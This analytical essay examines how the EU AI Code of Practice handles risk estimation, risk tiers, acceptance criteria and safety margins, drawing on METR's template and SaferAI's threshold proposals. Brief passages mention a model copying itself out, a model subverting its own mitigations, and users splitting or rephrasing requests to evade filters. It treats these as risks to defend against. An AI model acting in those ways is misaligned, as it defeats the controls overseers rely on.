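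This reply is more persuasive about the method than about the final figure, because a provider that rates a risk with a word instead of a number has to make the same guesses without showing them. Estimates improve when they can be checked against what happened, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm that anyone can directly link to AI. A rise in extortion might come from a new model, weaker policing or a change in the price of cryptocurrency. Without a way to separate these causes, a wrong estimate could go uncorrected for years.

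Murray and colleagues also point to older industries such as aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. But they accept that aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades. Engineers can also test an aircraft part repeatedly under controlled conditions, whereas criminals change their behaviour in response to defences. The comparison is therefore a better reason to start quantifying AI risk than to rely on the first results.

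Providers can avoid much of the problem by reporting ranges and the assumptions that affect them most. An estimate of "between nothing and EUR 60 million, mainly because the success rate is uncertain" gives the AI Office more information than a single figure and identifies what to test next. Murray and colleagues recommend a similarly modest use of their results, to compare risks and set priorities.

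### Would better methods make numbers compulsory?

Measure 3.4 allows an estimate in words, but it also requires "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods". These provisions could conflict if the best methods produce numbers.

The easiest way to reconcile the measure with the general standard for methods is to apply the standard to how a provider makes its estimate, not to the format of the result. A provider could then run a full simulation and summarise the result as "moderate". The measure explicitly permits qualitative estimates and gives "moderate" as an example, so the general standard can hardly prohibit that answer. On this reading, a provider does not breach the Code simply by leaving numbers out of its estimate.

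A provider that expresses its estimate in words still has to justify how it reached that estimate. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. If quantitative methods became clearly more accurate, a provider that relied on an informal discussion among staff would struggle to justify its choice under Measure 10.1, even if its competitors used the same method.

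It is debatable whether cyber risk has reached that point. A provider could argue that a method is not yet the standard when its developers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI Office could answer that the definition refers to the forefront of research and does not require a method to be mature. A sensible compromise would be to require the disciplined parts of the method, such as separate steps, several experts and explicit ranges, but not confidence in the total. For loss of control and harmful manipulation, structured judgement in words may remain the state of the art for longer.

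Better methods could also lead companies to include numbers in the Model Report, even if the rule on formats stays the same, because Measure 7.3 requires them to explain the results. A company that has calculated that expected damage will rise from EUR 40 million to EUR 60 million a year will struggle to argue that the AI Office needs to know only that the risk is "moderate".

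## How does a provider decide whether a risk is acceptable?

To decide whether it may release its model, a company needs a criterion as well as a risk estimate, such as EUR 20 million in extra extortion a year. Under Measure 4.1, it must write a criterion into its Framework for each systemic risk it has identified. It must also describe how it will use its criteria and justify why this "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It then applies the criteria to the model, with a safety margin for error and change.

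### What a risk tier must contain

For the four specified risks, the provider has to use risk tiers. The European Commission's text requires the provider to define measurable tiers in terms of what the model can do, although it may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

A provider has good reason to start from capabilities, because it can test them before release but can only guess how many criminal groups will use its model. A tier therefore has to mention a capability, and a limit on harm alone, such as "the model adds less than EUR 50 million of extortion damage a year", does not qualify. The provider could combine that limit with a capability or adopt it as an extra criterion, since the tiers are only a minimum.

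According to the glossary, each tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk". The provider should therefore have some idea of how much harm goes with each capability, but the measure does not require the provider to state the level of risk.

The glossary does not define "measurable". A tier such as "the model significantly helps amateurs" is hard to apply until the provider specifies which amateurs, which task, and how much help counts as significant. A study could confirm or refute a more specific statement, such as "the model raises the share of biology students who complete the task from 10% to 30%".

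Under Measure 4.1, only the tier has to be measurable, and a tier may consist of a capability alone, so a provider can comply without ever putting a figure on the risk it accepts. Some summaries make the requirement sound stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes it as a duty to establish "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable and keep risks below them.

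Because one tier must always lie ahead of the model, a company whose model passes its highest tier has to define a new one. Reaching a tier does not rule out release. The Framework must outline the mitigations that each tier calls for, and the model may go on the market if these make the risk acceptable. (The third draft of the Code had a tier that was "unacceptable" as such.)

A provider could satisfy this condition by setting a tier very high. If its only cyber tier were the ability to black out a continent unaided, its model would certainly not have reached that tier, but the tier would give no guidance about models that could do serious but lesser damage. An objection to such a tier would have to rest on the word "appropriate", which also applies to the tiers.

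A provider may use other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk is not one of the specified four. Damage to public mental health might qualify, since it may depend less on a model's capabilities than on how many lonely people talk to it every day. Harmful manipulation does not qualify, however hard it is to measure, because it is one of the four. Somewhat oddly, a provider may therefore judge a risk by estimated harm alone only if the risk is outside the four that the Code singles out.

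### A complete tier

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a template that companies can adapt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) dates from 13 August 2025 and had a single cyber tier. METR added a second in its revision of 18 November:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Carries out damaging cyberattacks by itself, for about the cost of human experts or less | Carries out sophisticated attacks over several days and across several systems |
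| Test | Solves hacking challenges that take a median expert 8 hours, with 50% reliability | The same, with challenges that take 40 hours |
| Before development | Security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the model | Security against sophisticated state attackers and against the model copying itself out; early warning to government cybersecurity agencies |
| Before internal use | Nothing specific | Full capabilities only for vetted teams, in isolated environments, with logs of all use |
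| Before release | Identity checks for advanced cyber uses; monitoring and bans; best-effort refusals and filters | Access only for highly vetted users; real-time monitoring; usage limits; direct contact with national authorities; a presumption against publishing the parameters |

The tiers are based on capabilities and have a number attached, and a company whose model has reached the first tier can watch for the second. They meet the requirements of Measure 4.1 in form.

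The tiers are less closely connected to actual harm. An attacker can usually try again, so 50% reliability is a demanding standard. A model that solves the eight-hour challenges only 20% of the time has not reached tier 1, but ten independent attempts would give an attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. The tiers also cover only attacks that the model carries out alone. In the extortion example, a model could help human criminals break in far more often and still remain below tier 1. METR acknowledges that companies may need additional tiers for the help a model gives people.

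Tier 2 takes its security requirement from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation, on which level 4 means protection against sophisticated state attackers. METR noted in the August version that measures for level 4 and above did not exist yet, although RAND had outlined them. A company that copied tier 2 in November might therefore have promised security it could not deliver. If so, it would have to delay development or rewrite the tier.

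For chemical and biological weapons, METR sets the tier at expert-level guidance that makes amateurs significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. To make this measurable, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if its results on biological tests are similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence shows otherwise. The developers of those three models had taken precautions in case the models had reached a similar level. The presumption is easy to apply, but a provider that uses it relies on other companies' caution instead of its own analysis of the risk. The tier also includes a number of deaths but no probability.

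METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank in both versions, perhaps because the drafters had not got round to it, but a provider that signs the Code has to define that tier.

METR does not recommend that companies adopt the template as it stands. It warns that the Code does not prescribe these tiers, that the mitigations may not be sufficient, and that the descriptions do not always explain how to measure a tier. In November, it added that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of real companies' documents, also warns that the examples are "illustrative only".

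METR explains why each tier is dangerous, for instance because a model in that tier removes the need for teams of skilled attackers. It does not argue that the listed mitigations make the remaining risk acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires that argument, so a company that copied the tiers would have to write it itself.

### What "acceptable" means

The safety chapter does not define "acceptable". Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which leaves the meaning of "acceptable" to the provider's judgement.

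A provider must justify its criteria by appealing to something outside them, such as a comparison with risks that society already tolerates, a legal standard from another industry, or benefits that outweigh the expected harm. If "acceptable" meant only that a risk met the provider's criteria, then any criteria, however lax, would ensure that the risk was acceptable, and the duty to justify them would be empty. The measure does not specify which kinds of outside justification count.

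The recitals give providers a little guidance on which risks to accept. In them, signatories recognise that they should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and that precaution is important, particularly where the data do not allow a complete assessment. A provider could hardly reconcile these principles with a policy of accepting every risk it cannot measure. But the principles do not help it decide whether to set the limit for acceptable damage at EUR 50 million or EUR 500 million a year.

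Providers choose their own acceptable level of risk, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, still sees an advantage in the measure. Providers must set their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before deciding on a release. According to CSET, almost no AI companies seemed to have defined acceptable levels of risk at the time, which left plenty of room for commercial interests to influence decisions.

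CSET's claim is too strong, although criteria written in advance are better than none. Under Measure 1.3, a provider may change its criteria by updating its Framework whenever appropriate, but it must explain the change in a changelog and send the AI Office the new version.

METR's template shows how large such a change can be. One of its tiers covers models that could greatly speed up AI research. In August, a model could reach this tier by completing, with 50% reliability, machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours. In November, METR raised the threshold to 40 hours and required stricter security. The template is not binding, but a provider could make the same change to its own Framework, and the AI Office would learn of it only afterwards.

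### Where the estimate comes in

A provider deciding whether a risk is acceptable must "take into account" what it learned from identifying and analysing the risk, including its estimate of the risk's probability and severity. The acceptance criteria need not include that estimate. CSET describes providers as comparing their risk estimates with their criteria, but they cannot make that comparison if the criteria mention only capabilities.

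Suppose a provider accepts the cyber risk of any model below METR's tier 1. Its new model can solve five-hour challenges, which puts it below tier 1, and the provider's staff estimate that the model will add EUR 20 million of extortion damage a year. They then learn that there are twice as many criminal groups as they thought. Their estimate doubles to EUR 40 million, but the model still meets the criterion because its capabilities have not changed.

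The text does not say how much weight a provider must give the estimate to have taken it into account. This provider could say that its managers read and considered the estimate. The AI Office could reply that the estimate played no part in the decision if it could not have changed it. The AI Office's reading fits the purpose of the chapter better.

A careful provider would avoid the argument by using the estimate to choose the tier. It could estimate the damage from models that solve five-hour, eight-hour and twenty-hour challenges, and set the tier below the point where the damage becomes too great. If it then learned that there were more criminal groups than it had assumed, it would have a reason to lower the tier.

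### The overall risk

The provider must also determine whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. METR notes that the Code requires a process for this but does not specify which. The simplest rule would be to accept the overall risk if every individual risk is acceptable.

Testing each risk separately allows risks to accumulate. If a model creates four independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is almost 4%. With ten such risks, it is nearly 10%. Someone who considers 1% barely tolerable may well object to 4%, even though each risk passed its own test.

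A model's systemic risks are unlikely to be independent. A single trick that gets past the model's refusals could unlock help with cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation at once. Such correlation makes an exceptionally bad year more likely, even though it does not change the expected damage.

The permitted formats for risk estimates make risks even harder to combine. A provider cannot add estimates of "moderate", "unlikely × high" and EUR 20 million. Even if it estimates every risk in numbers, it has to decide how many euros of damage are as bad as one death or a manipulated election.

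In August, METR listed three possible approaches:

- a limit on an outcome, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure
- a list of particular severe outcomes to avoid
- a score for the whole system, for instance from multiplying impact by likelihood

It kept only the last in November. Only the first can count every route to the same harm, whether a criminal or an uncontrolled model causes the damage. Multiplying impact by likelihood is simpler, but it hides the difference between a steady loss and a rare disaster.

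### How far the duty to justify helps

To justify a tier properly, a provider has to show how much harm could result from a model just below it and why that much harm is acceptable. Risk modelling can estimate the harm. A provider that cites only a capability, without describing the harm that goes with it, has not shown that its criteria "ensure" anything. The estimate is therefore important to the justification, even if it is not part of the criterion. The duty to justify also requires a provider that has only checked the risks one by one to explain why their total is acceptable.

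Deciding how much harm is acceptable means deciding who should bear a risk, and for whose benefit. Two providers could analyse the risk of extortion equally well, yet one could accept up to EUR 50 million of harm a year and the other up to EUR 5 billion. The AI Office might find the second provider's reasons unconvincing, but the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets no numerical limit that the provider would have exceeded.

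A provider might also argue that its model adds almost no risk because criminals can already use a competitor's equally capable model. This may be true of each release. But if every provider reasons this way, the total risk could grow through many small increases that each seemed acceptable. Measure 4.1 does not expressly forbid the argument, but it requires the provider to judge the overall risk stemming from its model. A comparison with a competitor also does not show that the competitor's risk was acceptable.

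### The safety margin

A provider must apply its criteria with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The measure sets no minimum size, but the margin must cover the limitations of three things, as well as changes and uncertainties in them:

- the sources of risk, for instance because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment, for instance because the tests did not draw out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments were wrong in the past
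- the mitigations, which people or the model itself might get round, switch off or subvert

In an invented example of the first two, a provider's tier begins when a model can solve eight-hour challenges, and its model can solve five-hour ones. The staff expect new tools to increase the length of challenge the model can solve by 30%, and they suspect that better testing would have added another 25%. Together, these adjustments raise the estimate to about 8.1 hours (5 × 1.3 × 1.25), so the provider should treat the tier as reached and apply its mitigations.

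The third source needs its own allowance, because an allowance for greater model capability would not cover a weak filter. A filter might block 99% of harmful requests in tests but only 95% when determined users try to get around it, which would let through five times as many. If the case for release depends on the filter, the risk should be acceptable even at the 95% rate.

METR does not quantify its margins, but it lists weaknesses that a provider should consider. Users can rephrase a harmful request to sound harmless, or split it into innocent-looking parts and send them to different models. Monitoring may identify a criminal only after the damage is done.

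The reference to past assessments lets providers base the margin on evidence. A provider can compare what its tests showed before each earlier release with what users later did with the model. If users regularly got 40% more out of its models than its tests had shown, a margin of 10% would be hard to defend.

An outsider needs to know both the tier and the margin to judge how strict a provider is. A tier at eight hours with the margin above leads to the same decision as a tier at about five hours with no margin. A provider could therefore announce a low tier and offset it with a thin margin, or do the reverse.

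### When the provider may not proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may not proceed with developing, releasing or using a model while the risks are unacceptable. "Use" includes the provider's own use, so the rule can apply to a model that writes code inside the company before it is released to customers.

The provider must complete the full assessment before release, but not at every earlier stage. During development, the decision may depend on lighter tests that the provider runs at trigger points it sets itself. METR suggests running these tests each time the effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools. It also suggests checking each time which tier the model has reached.

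If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the provider must add mitigations, repeat the assessment and, as necessary, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For example, a provider that plans to give its model new tools next month, and expects them to make the risks unacceptable, must act before that happens.

Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but it does little once the provider has published the parameters, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The provider cannot undo such a release, which is a good reason for a larger safety margin when deciding whether to go ahead.

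The provider decides. Measure 1.1 requires it to state in its Framework whether outsiders such as governments influence the decision and, if so, how, but it may state that they don't. In November, METR added an example of a stronger process, in which internal and external reviewers examine the proposed decision with at least as much information, staff and time as the model's testers had. The reviewers report to the people who oversee risk, who can demand more tests or mitigations before deciding.

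### Forecasts of the next tier

A provider may need some mitigations long before a model reaches the tier that calls for them. METR's template, for example, requires stronger security before development begins. Measure 1.1 requires the provider's Framework to include forecasts for every risk with tiers, and these should give the provider time to prepare.

A forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain the forecast's assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other providers. METR offers a form with blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a given number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

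Suppose a company's best model can solve hacking challenges that take ten hours, and that this limit has been doubling every four months. The model is already in METR's tier 1, and at that rate the company's best model would reach tier 2, at 40 hours, in about eight months. If the company needs a year to upgrade its security, it is already too late to finish the upgrade by then. Both the AI Office and the company's managers could see this from the forecast.

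The usefulness of a forecast depends on the tiers it refers to, because a provider that has set its next tier extremely high could honestly predict that it will not reach that tier for years. The recitals also state that information about future developments is subject to change, so a forecast that turns out wrong is unlikely to be a breach in itself.

### The reasons owed to the AI Office

The justification in the Model Report concerns a particular model rather than the criteria in general. Measure 7.2 requires the justification to include details of the safety margins. The provider must also explain how it reached its decision and whether outsiders, including independent testers, informed that decision.

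A provider can state more or less precisely the conditions under which its justification would fail. In the extortion example, it could write that the justification fails if more than 70 criminal groups use the model, or if users find a way past the model's refusals that works on most requests. Either event would then be a ground for updating the report. A condition such as "if circumstances change significantly" would make it much easier for the provider to argue that nothing relevant had happened. The measure does not require precise conditions, but vague ones would suggest that the provider does not know what its conclusion depends on.

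### Models that are similarly safe or safer

Companies release many models that are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones. Appendix 2 sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. A provider judges whether a model meets this condition separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

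The new model must have no materially different risk scenario, and it must not score higher than the reference model on light-weight tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The provider may disregard a negligible difference, or a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for errors in the comparison. METR asks companies to consider differences in the model's architecture and context of use as well. This is sensible because an equally capable model may do more harm in a product with far more users.

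The provider of a qualifying model does not need an external evaluation before release and does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates of its Model Report. The provider must still identify the risks, determine whether they are acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies.

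The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or have completed the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and its Model Report received by the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes if the provider developed the model itself. The provider must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

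A model from the second group may never have gone through anything like Measure 4.1. Its provider need not have set tiers for it, applied a safety margin or justified its risks to anyone. It counts as safe because it was already on the market and the provider has since had no reason to think otherwise. This standard is much weaker than the one for new models, and the absence of known harm may partly reflect how hard it is to trace harm to a particular model.

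This can do only limited damage because the new model is not allowed to be materially more capable than the old one. As the frontier advances, models from before July 2025 will be useful references only for models well behind it. The exception for minor increases is more worrying. A similarly safe model can become a reference once it has completed its assessment, and Appendix 2 does not expressly prevent a provider from building a chain of models, each using the previous one as its reference. Five successive increases of 3% would compound to about 16%. The provider would have to argue that no single step materially increased the risk, and the AI Office could reply that the steps together did.

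A reference model can lose its status, for instance after a serious incident. The provider then has six months to find another reference or to complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the provider to take the newer model off the market in the meantime, unless the incident gives it reason to conclude that the newer model's risks are unacceptable.

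## How do researchers propose to derive test thresholds from a risk tolerance?

A provider can define a tier such as "solves eight-hour hacking challenges" without working out how much harm a model just below it would do. Some researchers propose that providers first decide how much harm is tolerable, then derive the tiers from that. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for this. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the nine cyber models, published it five months before the Code came out.

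### From a tolerance to paired thresholds

The developer begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as a probability and an amount of damage per unit of time. If the damage is hard to quantify, the developer may describe the outcome in words and give a number only for its probability. Their example, which METR's August template also used, is a limit of 10% a year on the probability of damage to critical infrastructure. This is not a strict limit, since a developer that stayed at it for ten years would have about a 65% chance of at least one such incident.

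The developer then uses a risk model to translate the tolerance into thresholds for two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, usually a score on a test of dangerous capability. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well mitigations work, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get past the model's refusals. The developer sets the thresholds in pairs, so that if the model reaches a given score, the mitigations must reach a given level. If they cannot, the developer must pause development until they can.

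KCIs can measure how well the developer protects the model from theft or how hard the model is to misuse. For very capable models, Campos and colleagues add a third kind, which measures positive evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so. They noted that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method for getting strong evidence of this kind for large language models. A developer whose model needed such evidence would have to wait until researchers developed such a method.

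Most of this work does not require a finished model. Campos and colleagues want developers to do it before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure and still time to improve security. Developers can use the amount of computing power planned for training to predict which thresholds a model will probably reach. During training, they mainly have to run the tests and look for unforeseen risks.

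The tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold depend on one another, so any two of them fix the third. A developer can use the risk model to work out how strong the mitigations must be for a given tolerance and capability, or how capable the AI model may become for a given tolerance and the mitigations available. Campos and colleagues consider the second case more usual, because few mitigations exist for the most serious risks. A capability and its mitigations also imply a tolerance, even if the developer has never written one down.

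Campos and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional rule. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, the hacking challenges described earlier, the developer must maintain level 3 on RAND's scale of security against model theft. The rule is meant to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The original wording has damage "below" $500 million, apparently by mistake.) A real rule would need to require more, because security against theft does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

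They admit in a footnote that such links between capabilities and risks are hard to establish with current methods. The example therefore shows the form a rule should take but does not justify the 60% score. SaferAI has also turned the scheme into criteria for scoring companies' frameworks, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### The extortion scenario worked backwards

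The invented extortion scenario can supply the missing arithmetic. With its 1,000 attempts a year and EUR 2 million of damage per success, the damage would be EUR 2 billion if every attempt succeeded. Let u be the rise in the success rate that the AI model would cause without mitigations, and b the share of that rise which the mitigations remove. Then:

extra damage per year = EUR 2 billion × u × (1 − b)

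Suppose the tolerance is EUR 30 million of extra damage a year. Dividing by EUR 2 billion gives the condition:

u × (1 − b) ≤ 0.015

Without mitigations, the model may raise the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, from 2% to 3.5%. If mitigations halve the rise, then u, the rise before mitigations, may reach 3 points. An attacker who bypassed every safeguard could then have a success rate of 5%.

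The provider also needs a safety margin. If its tests may understate u by a factor of 1.5, a measured rise of 2 points could be a true rise of 3, so the measured limit falls to 2 points. The same tolerance gives a whole series of paired thresholds:

| Largest true rise in success rate | Largest measured rise | Share that mitigations must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 1 point | None |
| 3 points | 2 points | 50% |
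| 6 points | 4 points | 75% |
| 15 points | 10 points | 90% |

If the provider's best mitigations remove only half of the rise, the provider must stop when its tests show a 2-point rise. An outsider can also use the formula to work out a tolerance that a company has not stated. For example, a company that releases a model with a true rise of 6 points and mitigations that remove half of it has accepted EUR 60 million of extra damage a year.

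No test measures u directly, so the provider still has to connect it to the steps of the attack, and the KRI has to cover several of those steps together. In the earlier example, a model that raised the chance of breaking in from 60% to 90% raised the success rate of the whole attack from 2% to 3%. Even if the model made breaking in certain, the success rate would rise only to about 3.3%, which adds EUR 27 million and is within the tolerance. A threshold based on breaking in alone would therefore never require mitigation. But if the model raised the chance of breaking in to 90% and the chance of a later step from 45% to 75%, the attack would succeed 5% of the time, and the provider would need mitigations that removed half of the rise.

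The KCI needs similar care, because attackers can retry a blocked request, so b is not simply the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. If mitigations removed only a quarter of a 3-point rise instead of the expected half, the extra damage would be EUR 45 million rather than EUR 30 million.

Working backwards from the risk tolerance also takes into account the number of attackers, which tiers that mention only capabilities do not. If the provider learns that there are 100 criminal groups instead of 50, the limit on u × (1 − b) falls from 1.5 points to 0.75, and the provider has to change the tier. Campos and colleagues want developers to monitor such changes through external KRIs, such as the use of language models in cybercrime. The formula is still a simplification because it assumes that the AI model changes only the success rate, although the model could also attract new groups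 or help groups make more attempts.

### Should the tolerance decide, or only inform?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the tolerance a weaker role. (Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter.) It calls the tolerance a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do before it needs further safety measures. The paper treats compute thresholds, such as the Act's 10^25 operations, only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

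Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself. A capability can be a poor guide to harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society is prepared. But companies can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risks. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. US nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to judge which new requirements power plants need.

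One benefit of expressing risk tolerances in the same unit, such as expected deaths, is that a company can compare them across domains. A company that sets its cyber and biological tiers separately may accept far more expected harm from one than from the other without noticing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) describes the same difficulty across companies, whose different approaches make it hard to see how much each developer contributes to the overall risk.

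Koessler and colleagues also point out that considering likelihood may loosen a threshold. When they wrote, companies seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could cause a disaster. A threshold based only on that possibility might be stricter than necessary if few attackers could get access to the model or if defences were strong. A provider may therefore have a commercial reason to do the calculation.

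The two proposals differ mainly on what happens when a risk estimate exceeds the tolerance. Under Campos and colleagues' scheme, the developer must meet the required KCI or stop. As long as estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let them inform the decision but not determine it. A company could keep a capability threshold estimated to allow too much risk if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or if the capability had substantial benefits.

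A strict rule might stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, because estimates from SaferAI's own extortion model could differ more than tenfold depending on the kind of expert consulted. But if the decision is left to the company, a company under commercial pressure will usually find some reason to distrust an estimate that would delay its product. Koessler and colleagues suggest a sensible middle course, in which the company keeps some discretion over the release but crossing the threshold always has a consequence, such as notifying the board or the regulator, or running additional tests with outside evaluators.

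### Who should set the number?

Neither calculation shows that EUR 30 million is the right tolerance. A provider that chose EUR 2 billion could apply the same formula correctly and need no mitigation in this scenario.

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. They cite the precedent of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the aircraft manufacturer, sets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are a more legitimate choice than AI companies, because most of the people who might be harmed are neither the companies' customers nor their owners.

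Until regulators set a risk tolerance, Campos and colleagues want developers to set their own, document it and consult the public. They also want developers to justify any large departure from other industries' norms, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. This would give critics a figure to dispute, though it would not make the developers' choice legitimate.

The UK nuclear regulator uses two risk limits instead of one. According to Koessler and colleagues, it treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk lies between two such limits must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under a similar rule, an AI provider could not stop improving its safeguards just because its risk had fallen below the upper limit.

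An average such as EUR 30 million a year hides rare disasters. The Dutch nuclear regulator addresses these with limits that depend on the number of deaths. It accepts a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths, but only 1 in 10 million for one with 100 deaths, so the limit is a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths. Under a rule of this kind, the 1% chance of a EUR 2 billion loss would face a much stricter limit than steady extortion with the same expected damage.

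These precedents vary too widely for AI regulators to simply copy a figure from them. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A UK body treated a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office set the limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but probably not enough to explain a factor of 100,000.

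Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries instead of deriving them. Maritime regulators are an exception. They calculated the economic benefit of aviation per death, measured by company revenue, and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not capture benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

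A regulator would also have to specify what the limit covers. The US used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total almost unchanged. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among risks. With EUR 30 million for all cyber harm, a developer that allowed EUR 20 million for extortion would have EUR 10 million left for other cyber harm. Dividing the budget this way would keep the overall risk within the limit if the developer can express all the risks in the same unit.

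Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period for the risk tolerance would fit a company's yearly planning. But they note that someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so a one-year limit would miss that harm.

The baseline is just as important. In the extortion scenario, the provider compares its model with a world without AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. (Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair for the safety chapter.) If each model were compared only with the previous one, five successive models could each add EUR 30 million and meet the tolerance, even though together they would add EUR 150 million.

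Two other works give reasons to doubt that companies can fill the gap alone. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which covers high-risk AI systems more broadly, calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates and notes that no major jurisdiction has yet done this. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI developers borrow the language of nuclear and defence safety for thresholds that nobody can verify, which gives those thresholds only "a veneer of safety". The same criticism would apply to a numerical tolerance based on estimates that were little more than guesses.

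### Weak data and divided experts

The most serious objection to a numerical tolerance is that nobody can yet estimate a model's risk well enough to know whether it exceeds the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues accept this. They point out that past incidents are scarce and that the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

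*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that shows what this means for a test threshold. Cybersecurity experts considered one step of an attack on a large US company, the development and deployment of malware. They were told that a criminal group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then estimated the group's chances with a language model that could solve a particular Cybench task but none harder. The experiment used five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

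The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If malware were a step in the extortion scenario with the same baseline, an increase to 40% would raise the success rate of the whole attack from 2% to 3.2% and add EUR 24 million of damage, so the provider would need no mitigations. An increase to 65% would raise the success rate to 5.2% and add EUR 64 million, so mitigations would have to remove more than half of the rise. The provider's decision would therefore depend on which end of the experts' range it used.

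Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard problems. The other replied that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware must handle many connected problems, so solving the puzzles is weak evidence that a model could help with real malware.

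A developer might set the threshold at the point where AI raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is how Campos and colleagues suggest choosing test tasks. Everyone in the first group thought a model that could solve a 42-minute task would already have reached that point, but nobody in the second group thought so even for a task of about two hours. The two groups would therefore have set very different capability thresholds from the same risk tolerance.

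The experiment was only a pilot, and its figures are weak evidence. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the experiment. The experts had 15 minutes for each task. Some felt inclined to raise their estimates simply because each task was harder than the last.

Murray and colleagues conclude that more tests of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. The groups already agreed on which puzzles the model could solve, but not on what this meant for real attacks. An uplift study of malware development would address that question more directly. Until such studies exist, a regulator could use the whole range of estimates instead of the average. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities, meaning explicit degrees of belief, to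 capture the uncertainty where there is no consensus. A cautious regulator could then set the capability threshold from the high end of the range, though this would also stop some models that were safe.

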